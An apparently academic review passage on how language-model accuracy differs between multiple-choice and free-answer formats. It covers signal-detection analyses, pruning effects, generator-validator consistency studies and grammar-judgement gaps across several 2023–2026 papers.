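*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) provides data for a test. Lee and Son asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error in lists of 4 to 100 sentences. They used the same 30 target sentences at every list length and drew 1,000 random sets of correct sentences for each target at each length. The predictions below come from converting each model's four-option accuracy to d′ and using that d′ in the formula for 100 options. The data are from the harder of their two conditions.

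| Model | 4 options, observed | 100 options, predicted | 100 options, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 87% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 76% | 71.7% |
| HyperCLOVAX Think | 92.6% | 56% | 21.2% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 46% | 56.6% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 31% | 14.0% |

The formula predicts the scores of the two Gemini models well. A.X-4.0 scores higher than predicted, which can happen when most of the target sentences are easy for a model and a few are very hard, because it can still pick out the easy ones from a longer list. HyperCLOVAX and EXAONE score far lower than predicted. With 100 options, HyperCLOVAX chose one of the first ten 53 percentage points more often than the correct answer appeared there, and EXAONE did so 31 points more often. These two models seem to have stopped comparing the sentences and chosen by position instead.

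Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, that accuracy falls as lists grow from 5 to 160 options, on tasks that include medical diagnosis and answering questions from several documents. They scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its number. On longer lists, the right answer's score dropped sharply while the wrong options' scores stayed fairly stable. The formula assumes that d′ does not depend on m, so it cannot capture a change in the evidence for the right answer.

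Longer prompts do not seem to be the main cause, since adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed accuracy by only a few points on average. But the model had more trouble picking right answers placed late in the list, and its accuracy at 160 options rose by about 20 points when Lin and colleagues combined answers over shuffled orders or split the list into small groups.

On some tasks the number of options hardly matters, although a d′ of 2 should give 79% accuracy with 5 options and 66% with 11. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compares those two list lengths on 300 school mathematics problems and finds no significant difference for GPT-4o or the Llama models. A model that works out the answer first only has to find it in the list, so extra wrong options do little harm. On short reasoning puzzles, every model's score differed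 significantly between the two lengths, and was usually higher with 5 options.

The formula also treats wrong options as interchangeable. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) finds that which wrong option a model picks depends systematically on its ability. Recording which wrong option a model picked, not only that it was wrong, doubled the statistical information each question gave about the model.

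It is therefore risky to treat free generation as a forced choice with a very large m. m has no obvious value, and a few strong competing answers can matter more than thousands of weak ones, as in the toy case. A model also builds its answer one token at a time instead of comparing complete answers, and several wordings may be correct. Finally, a list of options puts the right answer in the prompt, which may increase the evidence for it.

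In the test of words for relatives, GPT-OSS-120B picked correctly 68 times out of 75, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5. At that d′, the formula would need roughly 300 options to give the 36% accuracy of the model's written messages. A model choosing a word for "grandmother" is unlikely to have 300 equally plausible alternatives, so most of the gap must have other causes, which could include one or two dominant wrong terms.

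### One model, two estimates of sensitivity

If d′ measured a stable ability, different tests of the same model should give similar values. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on three small models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data.

In the larger of Cacioli's two tests, each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, making 168,000 trials in all. He used the logarithm of each answer's length-normalised probability as the evidence. He treated right answers as target trials and wrong answers as blank trials, then calculated how far apart the two distributions of evidence were. Because the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones, he used d_a, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spread.

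For the other test, he gave each model 2,000 of the questions with four options and converted the accuracy to d′ with the set-size integral. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 97.5% (d′ = 3.31), Mistral on 94.5% (d′ = 2.85) and the base model on 80.4% (d′ = 1.91). Their free answers to TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, gave a d_a of 1.39, 1.97 and 1.45, in the same order, at a temperature of 1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct therefore scored highest of the three when choosing among options and lowest when answering freely.

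The reversal is uncertain. Mistral's estimate depended on how Cacioli grouped the evidence into bins, and a method he considers more reliable put it between 1.45 and 1.59, close to the other two. The four-option scores are also too close to 100% to give a precise d′. In Hacker and Ratcliff's table, an increase from 97% to 99% with four options raises d′ from 3.22 to 3.80.

Even with better data, there is no strong reason to expect the estimates to match. The four-option test measures whether a model ranks the right answer above three others to the same question. The free-answer test measures whether a model gives higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, often across different questions. The free-answer test is closer to the confidence measures in human studies.

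The score also depends on which wrong answers are used. Cacioli compared the probabilities of correct answers with those of the model's own errors, and d_a was about 0 in most conditions. When he replaced the errors with randomly chosen wrong answers, d_a rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. The model's own errors are a harsh comparison because the model had already produced them instead of the right answer. They correspond to the two strong rivals in the toy case, and a four-option test that leaves them out will give a much higher score.

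### Why temperature is not a pure change of criterion

Payoffs can shift a person's criterion while the stimulus, and therefore d′, stays the same. Cacioli predicted that temperature would affect a language model in the same way, because it rescales the output probabilities without changing the logits. He expected the AUC to stay constant to within 0.016.

The AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 from the lowest temperature to the highest for all three models on both question sets. For the base model on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.751 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.857 at 2.0. Over the same range, the criterion shifted from −2.51 to −1.43 and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

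In the toy distribution, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the AUC but makes the model answer correctly less often. Dividing the logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the model samples the right answer 17.6% of the time, and nearly all its errors are the two strong rivals, which are more probable than the right answer. Only about 1% of the errors are less probable than the right answer, so the AUC is 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the model samples the right answer 12.6% of the time, but 65% of its errors are the twenty weak answers, which are less probable than the right answer, so the AUC is 0.65.

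The answers have the same order at both temperatures, so any likelihood test that compares them gives the same result. Temperature has changed which wrong answers get into the data, as if a human experiment changed the pictures on the screen whenever the payoffs changed. Cacioli also concludes that the higher AUC reflects the spread of the probabilities, not better factual knowledge.

### Errors in marking free answers

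Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but free answers need a scorer to decide whether the text matches the expected answer. Cacioli's scorer compared each answer with a list of accepted names and allowed small differences in spelling. A human check of 1,200 of its decisions found that it rarely accepted a wrong answer (1.3%) but had a missed-match rate (correct answers marked as wrong) of 30.1%. Most misses occurred because the list lacked a valid name for the answer, and about a third because the model wrote too many words around the answer.

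Cacioli argues that the misses lower every estimate in the same way, since the same questions produce the same wordy answers at every temperature. This is hard to reconcile with his main finding that temperature changes the answers. The argument also doesn't support comparisons between formats, because the four-option test has no such misses.

The base model shows how large the effect could be. Its recorded accuracy was 59.2% in free generation at the lowest temperature and 80.4% when choosing among four options. If the scorer rejected 30.1% of the model's correct answers and accepted 1.3% of its wrong ones, its true accuracy in free generation would be about 84%, and the gap would disappear. If the 30.1% is instead the share of rejected answers that were correct, the true accuracy would be about 71%, and roughly half the gap would remain.

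Gekhman and colleagues avoided string matching because it misjudges paraphrases and answers that are more or less specific than the expected one. They had a language model compare each answer with the correct one, and had people evaluate its judgements. They also restricted their questions to relations with a single unambiguous answer, such as a book's author. Even so, their Volvo question has two acceptable answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo". The model never wrote the expected "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so a scorer that accepted only that name would have marked every "Volvo" as an error.

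## Choosing the right answer but failing to generate it

Overall scores cannot show whether a model fails the same questions in both formats. To find out, researchers put each question to the model twice, once with options and once without, and sort the results into four cells. *Choice-only* items, which a model gets right when choosing but not when writing, are the ones that resemble perception without awareness. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult patient cases, includes a small example with seven models and six cases:

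| | Right when writing | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Right when choosing | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong when choosing | 10 | 24 |

There were 8 passes with options and 12 without, a difference that could be due to chance. But the result changed with the format in 16 of the 42 pairs, and only two pairs passed in both formats. Six of the ten pairs that passed only without options came from a single case about the neck.

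### What pruning does to answers

Pruning removes some of a model's weights so that it takes less compute to run. Wen and colleagues pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B with a standard method called WANDA, and asked the model the same questions before and after. They kept only the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, so any later failures were on questions it could answer before pruning.

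The questions came from TyDiQA, a multilingual dataset, with 200 in each of nine languages. The model wrote its answers with greedy decoding and chose among four candidates by likelihood. One round of pruning hurt some languages much more than others, lowering written accuracy by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

Among the items the intact model got right in both formats, 12% became choice-only in English, meaning the model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it. The share was 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Few items failed in both formats. Across languages, about 28% of items became choice-only, compared with 39% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 50% for Phi-3-mini. Qwen3 models smaller than 8B lost the ability to choose about as much as the ability to write.

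Wen and colleagues also listed candidate answers in the prompt and had the model write its answer. The list helped only when it included the right answer. Accuracy was then 75.8%, compared with 46.9% with no list, 42.2% with three wrong answers listed, and 32.1% with four unrelated candidates. These figures probably describe the model before pruning, since 46.9% is also the intact model's accuracy in another of their tests. The intact model chose correctly on 90.0% of questions, so the gap between choosing and generating was more than 40 points even before pruning.

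In the choice-only items, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 after pruning, compared with 17 for questions that the intact model had already failed. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so the model misses the right answer even if that answer's first token drops only to second place.

Decoding methods that explore more than one answer often recovered the right one. On 100 questions per language, the pruned model failed 560 questions under greedy decoding. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step instead of one, found the right answer to 20.2% of these when it kept five. At least one of ten samples was right for 30.2%. Pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of all questions that ten samples could solve barely changed (57.0% before and 56.3% after).

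Showing the model one worked example also cut the accuracy lost to pruning, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. In Bengali, where choice-only items were most common, the loss fell only from 10.0 points to 7.5, and drawing ten samples recovered 12% of the failures. So the model's ability to choose the right answer in Bengali was a poor guide to whether it could be made to write it.

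### Could the model be guessing or matching words?

Some choice-only items must be lucky guesses. If pruning had erased every answer the model could no longer write, the model would have to pick at random among four options for those items. On average, it would choose correctly on a quarter of them, which would become choice-only, and be wrong in both formats on the rest. Guessing would therefore make only 25% of all items choice-only on average, even if the pruned model could write no answers.

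The share of items answered correctly by choosing but not by generating is 12% in English and above 25% in Russian, Arabic, Swahili and Bengali. As a rule of thumb, lucky picks should number about a third of the items that fail both ways. Guessing could therefore produce the 12% in English only if another 36% of items had failed both ways, and few did. If 6% had, luck would account for about two percentage points of the share.

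A model might also choose correctly by eliminating options, without knowing the answer. Wen and colleagues took the wrong options from the answers to other questions in the same language, so a question about a date might come with a person's name and a place. As a control, they replaced these with the three answers that shared the most three-character sequences with the right one. The choice-only share fell only slightly, from 27.2% to 26.5%.

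This control does not address a more serious problem. Each prompt contained a passage, and in datasets of this kind the passage normally contains the answer. Wrong options borrowed from other questions would rarely appear in it, so a model could choose well by favouring whichever option repeats words from the passage, without working out what the question asks. Using wrong options from the same passage would test this. Because of the passage, the experiment also measures how well a model extracts an answer from the text in front of it, and is weak evidence about its stored knowledge.

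The scoring adds to the doubt because it may count true answers as failures. Wen and colleagues illustrate their finding with the question "When were the Azores discovered?" The intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The pruned model still chose the right option, and it ranked the first token of the right answer third, though that token is presumably "Around", which could also begin many wrong dates. The pruned model's written answer is true but less specific, since 1427 is in the 15th century. The scorer would have marked it wrong because it searched for the expected wording. One item cannot show how common such cases are, but as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the benefit from a single example is what one would expect if many failures were matters of style.

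Another problem is that some of the selected items, all of which the intact model got right, will have been narrow successes, and any disturbance will turn a few of these into failures. If half the English questions passed the selection, losing 12% of them would lower written accuracy by six points, yet the net loss in English was 1.1 points. If both figures describe the same questions, the pruned model must have gained nearly five points on questions that the intact model had failed. Much of the 12% loss may therefore be ordinary instability. Rewording the prompt for the intact model would show how much instability to expect without pruning. The much larger net loss in Swahili is harder to explain this way.

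### When the two formats ask for different things

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, report a far wider gap. They worked with native speakers to write 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. They compared the formats on 59 questions, each asked in three combinations of English and Igbo. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time (4 of 177).

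The items are paired, but the tasks are not equivalent. With options, the model only had to give a letter, while without them it had to explain the cultural reasoning in two to four sentences. A linguist marked each explanation from 0 to 2 for accuracy, and only a 2 counted as fully correct. Someone might know what a kola nut that splits into five means to a family and still not earn full marks for explaining it.

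The choosing task may also have been too easy. For a proverb about sharing within the extended family, one wrong option recommended equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model could reject that option without having learned anything about the Igbo. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 99.0% of the English multiple-choice questions right.

Only one person, a linguist, marked the explanations. An automated judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave higher marks, and its accuracy marks agreed with the linguist's little more than expected by chance. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the judge is too lenient, but without a second human marker they cannot rule out that the linguist was unusually strict.

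The result for GPT-OSS-120B, the model from the kinship test, has a further problem because the model's reasoning before each answer counted towards its output limit. This left 5,640 of its 19,536 multiple-choice responses empty. Uzor and colleagues reran those with a higher limit, but did not do the same for the written explanations, where an empty answer scored zero.

The models probably have little knowledge of Igbo culture. The linguist classed 93% of the explanations written for English prompts as mainly hallucination (invented content). But subtracting 2.3 from 87.0 does not measure how much knowledge the model has but cannot express. A fairer test would require a short answer with the same meaning as the correct option.

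### Starting the answer

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models miss answers because they get the first token wrong, using factual questions with no passage to read. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue with greedy decoding. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and half of the errors, depending on which of the 16 models was tested. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the model had ranked the right first token second to fifth, and under a third where it had ranked that token below 1,000th. Supplying a random token lowered accuracy.

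The first token of an answer is also a clue, since anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To separate the effect of this clue from information the model already had, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer, then tested each question with its own first token and with its partner's. They chose pairs for which the model had rated the two tokens about equally likely, and used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates.

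Either token usually made the model change its answer. But the model was more confident in what it wrote after the correct token on 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%. Treated as a forced choice between two intervals, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4 to 0.6. The models had some information about which start was right, but much less than in the kinship choices, which imply a d′ of 2.5.

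Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question starting with each of 36 possible first characters, then used the model's own scores to choose among the answers. At least one answer was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but choosing by score helped only about as much as beam search, because the model usually scored its original wrong start higher than the correct one.

### When models reason first

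Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, so they can list possible answers and compare them. If multiple-choice options help mainly by supplying possible answers, reasoning should narrow the gap between choosing and generating.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that language models can choose answers they fail to generate. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with and without reasoning. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question is where the gig took place, and the reverse question is which band played it. Among facts that GPT-5 had stored, it could write the answer to 82.9% of direct questions but only 74% of reverse ones without reasoning. When the models could choose from several options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones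 for any of the 13. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two when it had to write the answer.

Calderon and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models they tested, store 95% to 98% of the facts, since they can reproduce them when given the original Wikipedia text up to the missing name or date. Yet these models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it.

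The definitions exaggerate this contrast. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently, it would appear to store 99% of the facts and recall only 66%, even though all the tests were equally hard. Results for the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so the actual exaggeration should be smaller. The improvement from reasoning does not depend on this difference in definitions, because the rule for recall is the same with reasoning on and off.

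Reasoning may help even when the model doesn't check candidate answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning on simple factual questions often lists possible answers and related facts. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so the extra computation itself was useful. They then extracted a short list of facts from the real reasoning and gave it to the model with reasoning off, which recovered most of the remaining benefit. They had removed statements that revealed the answer, but the list could still mention it in passing, so candidates may have contributed too.

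Having a model list candidate answers helps little if it cannot tell which is right. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes attempts to predict the position a particular person would take. When prompted to list several positions with probabilities, a Gemini Flash model included the right one in 73.2% of cases. It then picked the right one in 34.8% of those cases, compared with 25% for a random pick from four. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 25%, lower than when it simply answered. Models can also replace right answers with wrong ones when they review what they have written. In a study by Rahmani and colleagues, this made accuracy level off or decline after it had improved in the first round or two of review.

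Mathematics shows the opposite problem. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) used a language model to compare sampled solutions two at a time and choose the best. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions to problems from a Harvard–MIT competition, and 57.0% of the problems had no correct solution in the sample. When there was a correct solution, the procedure chose it 97% of the time. Testing whether the judge would recognise a correct solution to the other problems would require adding one to the sample.

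Newer models also show smaller gaps on questions about the news, though the gaps remain. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared answers to one day's questions with and without five options. Without the options, accuracy fell by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% for Grok 4, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o mini. Lucky guesses explain part of the gap, since a model that found 70% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 76% with five options. The version without options also marked "I could not find" as wrong, while a cautious model could still pick an answer when given options. The study attributes the smaller gaps to better retrieval of specific information, so reasoning may not be the cause.

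Supplied options can also include a response that a model would rarely generate on its own. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a user's preference and the same request in two situations. The preference should guide the reply in only one of them. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The right reply is the hand-poured coffee if the user has enough credit, or the self-serve urn if the user can afford only that.

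Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations, but when it wrote its own reply to the second, it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee elsewhere later. The eight models chose correctly in both situations for 23.6% to 66.4% of the pairs, where random picking would give 12.5%. They wrote correct replies to both for 3.6% to 18.3%. Lu and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly, because the two tests score success differently and exclude different pairs.

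A paired analysis avoids part of that problem by including only the pairs where a model had chosen correctly in both situations. In 71.8% to 92.2% of these pairs, the model still relied on the preference in both of its written replies. The models had enough information about the situation to reject the preferred coffee when a list offered the urn, but they mostly kept to the preference when they wrote their own replies.

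## Generating the right answer but failing to recognise it

In September 2023 ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but when given a separate prompt it called "7+8=15" false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to introduce the opposite gap, in which a model produces an answer and then rejects it. They call the model the generator when it writes an answer and the validator when it judges one. A model has generator-validator consistency when the two agree.

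If consistency were measured by showing a model its own answers and counting how often it called them correct, a model that always said yes would score 100%. Li and colleagues avoided this by making the expected verdict random. On arithmetic questions, they asked for a right answer on some trials and a wrong one on others, and counted the model as consistent when its verdict matched the request. On trivia questions, the model wrote one correct and one misleading answer, then had to pick the correct one when shown both in random order. A model that ignores the answers will score about 50% on either version.

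In June 2023 tests, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average across five tasks. Its consistency ranged from 95.3% on trivia, through 75.6% on arithmetic, to 52.0% on a task that required staying faithful to a persona whose beliefs conflicted with the request.

These scores don't show whether the generator or the validator erred, so the 75.6% for arithmetic does not mean that GPT-4 rejected a quarter of its correct sums. If a model is asked for a wrong sum but writes the right one by mistake, and the validator correctly says "true", the pair counts as inconsistent. If the generator ignored the request on 20% of trials and the validator never erred, consistency would be 80%. A model that wrongly answers 16 and then approves it counts as consistent.

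Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, only on its own pairs in which generator and validator agreed. Three rounds of this raised its consistency from 65% to 94%, whereas training on all the pairs left it at 63%. Its written answers and verdicts also became more accurate, although the training used no answer key. That would be hard to explain if the generator and validator always made the same mistakes, because their agreement would then be no guide to which answers were right.

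### The generative AI paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that such failures are typical of these models. They hypothesised that if a person and a model generate equally good answers on a task, the person will do clearly better on a test of understanding for the same task, because people usually need to understand something before they can produce it well.

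In one of two tests of understanding, the selective test, models and crowd workers picked the correct response from a list. The workers also judged whether responses written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people were correct. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing correct responses but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models did so on 7 datasets.

When GPT-4 had to pick out the right summary of a document, it was correct every time if the wrong summaries were off-topic, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. With five options or fewer, 19% is below chance, which would mean that something in the wrong summaries led the model to choose them. However, the model was choosing among summaries it had not written. It could write an acceptable summary and still prefer a bad one to the reference summary,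 so this test does not show a model failing to recognise its own answer.

The interrogative test comes closer, because the model answers questions about text it has just produced. GPT-4 wrote a story about three people building a house after years of sketching designs, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. West and colleagues did not measure how well people do on this test, but assumed that they would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. That is plausible for a short story, but it leaves the size of the gap unknown. Their evidence from images is even weaker as evidence of a gap between two abilities in one system, because Midjourney drew the pictures while CLIP and OpenCLIP chose among them.

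### Comparing scores over many candidates

A test of consistency on the answers a model writes ignores all the answers it might have written. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compare two scores for every candidate answer. For a question and a candidate A, they define

l_V = log [P(Yes) / P(No)]

l_G = log [P(A) / (1 − P(A))]

The validator score l_V comes from a prompt that asks whether a candidate answer A is correct. It equals the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit if each word is a single token. The generator score l_G comes from a prompt that asks for an answer, and P(A) is the probability of A's first token. The measure of consistency is the Pearson correlation between the two scores over many questions and candidates, which equals 1 if the points lie on one rising straight line.

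Results from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, show why this is a stricter test. The model agreed that a poodle is a mammal, but it was unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal", which ranked 554th among all the examples. It also made the same error as ChatGPT, answering no when asked whether olives are fruit even though "fruit" was its most likely next token after "Olives are a kind of".

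The correlation for this model was 0.76 across all the category questions, 0.55 among correct candidates and 0.45 among incorrect ones. The overall figure is higher because a fairly accurate model gives correct candidates higher scores on both measures, which produces a correlation even if the two scores are unrelated within each group.

RankAlign is also the name of a training method that makes the validator follow the generator. It takes two pairs of a question and an answer, finds which answer the generator considers more likely, and trains the model to say "Yes" to that one with a higher probability. The quantity it minimises is

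−log σ(β[log P(Yes | w) − log P(Yes | l)])

where w is the pair that the generator favours, l is the other, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly a difference counts. The loss shrinks as the validator's order comes to match the generator's. The average gain in correlation was 0.318, and on the category questions Gemma-2-2B went from 0.76 to 0.94.

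Agreement between two scores can improve because one of them gets worse, and some of these gains came with worse performance. On the category questions, the AUC of the validator's scores fell from 0.970 to 0.935. On a test of synonyms, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the generator almost stopped ranking correct synonyms near the top. The average of one divided by the rank of each correct answer fell from 0.179 to 0.0002.

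In July 2026 most of the same team revised both the definition and the training in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They point out that raw generator scores should not match validator scores even in a perfect model. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right answers to a question about blocked blood flow to the heart, so a good validator should accept both, but a good generator will nearly always write "heart attack" because it is the common term.

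Their correction uses an idealised speaker who is unsure which answers are right. When asked for a right answer, the speaker writes only answers that they currently take to be right, and when asked for a wrong answer, only those they take to be wrong. The probability of writing y on request for a right answer, P_G(y), is then the probability that y is right, P_V(y), times the chance of choosing y if it is right. In the same way, the probability of writing y on request for a wrong answer, P_G′(y), is 1 − P_V(y) times the chance of choosing y if it is wrong. Dividing one by the other gives

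P_V(y) / (1 − P_V(y)) = [P_G(y) / P_G′(y)] × r(y)

where r is the chance of choosing y if it is wrong divided by the chance of choosing it if it is right. If r is about 1, the validator's log-odds should equal log P_G − log P_G′, which Rodriguez and colleagues call the frequency-corrected generator score.

For example, suppose the speaker is 95% sure that each medical term is right, and would choose "heart attack" 80% of the time if it is right and "myocardial infarction" 4% of the time if it is right. The raw generator probabilities are 0.76 and 0.038, a twentyfold difference. Now suppose the speaker is asked for a wrong answer, and would choose each term a tenth as often if it is wrong. The probabilities are then 0.004 and 0.0002. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 190 for both terms, so their corrected scores are equal. Here r is 0.1, far from 1, but this doesn't affect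 the ranking because r is the same for both answers. The correction would fail if some answers were much more tempting as mistakes than others.

The new training method, FLORA, uses the corrected score and reverses the direction of training, so the generator learns to rank answers to a question in the same order as the validator does. It also uses some labelled answers, and two of its three tasks need long outputs, such as code. Compared with the strongest earlier method, the correlation rose by up to 27 points and the AUC of the generator's scores by up to 7.3 points. Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks on which the validator was already better than the generator. Where the validator is wrong, as with 7+8, this kind of training would push a model away from its correct answer.

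### Options that mislead

A correlation over many candidates can be low for several reasons, so it is useful to count directly the right answers that a model produces but fails to choose. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides such a count. Models were asked 1,080 questions about recordings from 10 minutes to over two hours long, each both with four options and as an open question. Language models scored the open answers against a list of required points. The table covers five commercial models, three from Google's Gemini series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series.

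| | Open answer right | Open answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right option chosen** | 21% | 19% |
| **Wrong option chosen** | 6% | 15% |

An open answer counts as right here if it earned at least 80% of the marks and wrong if it earned at most 20%. Huang and colleagues excluded the remaining 39% or so of the pairs, which had partly right answers. The two formats agree only loosely, since the marks for the open answers predict whether the models chose the right option with an AUC of only 0.65.

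The 19% are questions that the models could answer only when given options, and many of those correct answers may have been guesses. When the models' open answers were wrong, they still chose the right option 56% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions without access to the recordings.

The 6% belong to the reverse gap and make up 22% of the cases in which the open answer was clearly right. On one question that asked for a summary, all five models gave the right answer when they had no options. With options, four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer, although their original answer was on the list. None of the models had given the dramatic answer without options, so it can't have been quite like the strong rivals in the earlier toy example. The four models seem to have chosen it only because it was in the prompt.

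The benchmark's design makes such cases more likely. Huang and colleagues kept a question only if a language model got it wrong both with no information about the recording and with a transcript of the speech. This removes questions that are easy to guess, but it also favours questions with a wrong option that language models tend to choose. The 6% is therefore a poor guide to how often wrong options mislead models on ordinary tests.

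### The inarticulate gap

Grammar allows a cleaner comparison because both tests can use the same two sentences. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, October 2026) uses 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflected word, as in "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide". In the direct test, a model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the explicit test, the prompt contains both sentences and an instruction to reply with 1 or 2 to identify the grammatically correct one.

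The inarticulate gap is a model's accuracy on the direct test minus its accuracy on the explicit test. It is positive when the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability more often than it states the correct judgement. Chance is 50% on both tests, and neither has a cutoff, so a conservative criterion cannot produce the gap. The model writes nothing in the direct test, but the test is close to generation because a model that gives "acts" a higher probability than "act" is more likely to write "acts".

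For Google's Gemma 3 models, the gap shrinks as the models get larger. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, it falls from 0.473 for the base model with 1 billion parameters to 0.070 for the base model with 27 billion. A gap of 0.473 means that the smallest model was at most 52.7% accurate on the explicit test, barely above chance, and it may not have treated the prompt as a question. In post-trained models, which have been taught to follow instructions, the gap falls from 0.228 to 0.038 over the same range of sizes. In languages with little text on the web, the gap stays near 0.04 at every size because the models score close to chance on the direct test, so there is little knowledge that the explicit test could fail to detect.

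Among the largest post-trained models from each of six families, Llama 3 had the widest gap, averaging 0.219 over all 101 languages. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had a gap of −0.062, meaning that it chose the grammatical sentence when asked more often than it assigned that sentence the higher probability.

The gap turned negative because Gemma 4's direct score fell further than its explicit score during post-training, so it doesn't show that the model learned to express its grammatical knowledge better. The direct score fell from 85.6% to 76.1%, and the explicit score from 84.4% to 82.3%. A small gap between two readouts can therefore result from the stronger one getting worse as well as from the weaker one improving. Some of the drop in the direct score may come from the format, since Chen and Jumelet tested post-trained models inside the chat template, where a bare sentence about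 a points system is unusual.

Chen and Jumelet describe a positive gap as knowledge a model has but "cannot articulate". Hu and Levy argued in 2023 that questions about grammar also test the ability to follow instructions, and the results for small base models fit that explanation well. Chen and Jumelet switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it, so their results don't show whether reasoning would close the gap.

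### Reasoning models and their own mistakes

Newer reasoning models seem to be better judges. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) asked models to write as someone from a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930. One question was how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would describe Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The correct answers came from texts of the period. When a model's answer scored below 0.5 out of 1, the model had to choose between that answer and the authentic text. Every reasoning model chose the authentic text more often than chance, 71% to 84% of the time. By the forced-choice formula, this corresponds to a d′ between about 0.8 and 1.4.

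Underwood and colleagues note that this conflicts with West and colleagues' findings. They suggest that imitating the past may be an unusual task, much easier to criticise than to perform, or that reasoning may have changed the balance between generating and judging. The pattern also resembles blind insight, in which people whose choices are no better than chance can still partly tell their right choices from their wrong ones.

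The experiment did not test the reverse gap because it included only poor answers. A model that rejected everything it had written, good or bad, would have scored 100%, just as a validator that says yes to everything would score perfectly if every answer were good. Including answers that deserve to win would fix this. Style could also reveal which passage a machine wrote, since Underwood and colleagues found that no model fully escaped a recognisable machine style. A model that preferred the more authentic-sounding passage would do well on this test, but that preference would not help it judge whether 7+8 is 15.

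### Two theorems about generating and judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal result that bears on whether judging an answer should be easier than producing one. Roughly stated, a model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid.

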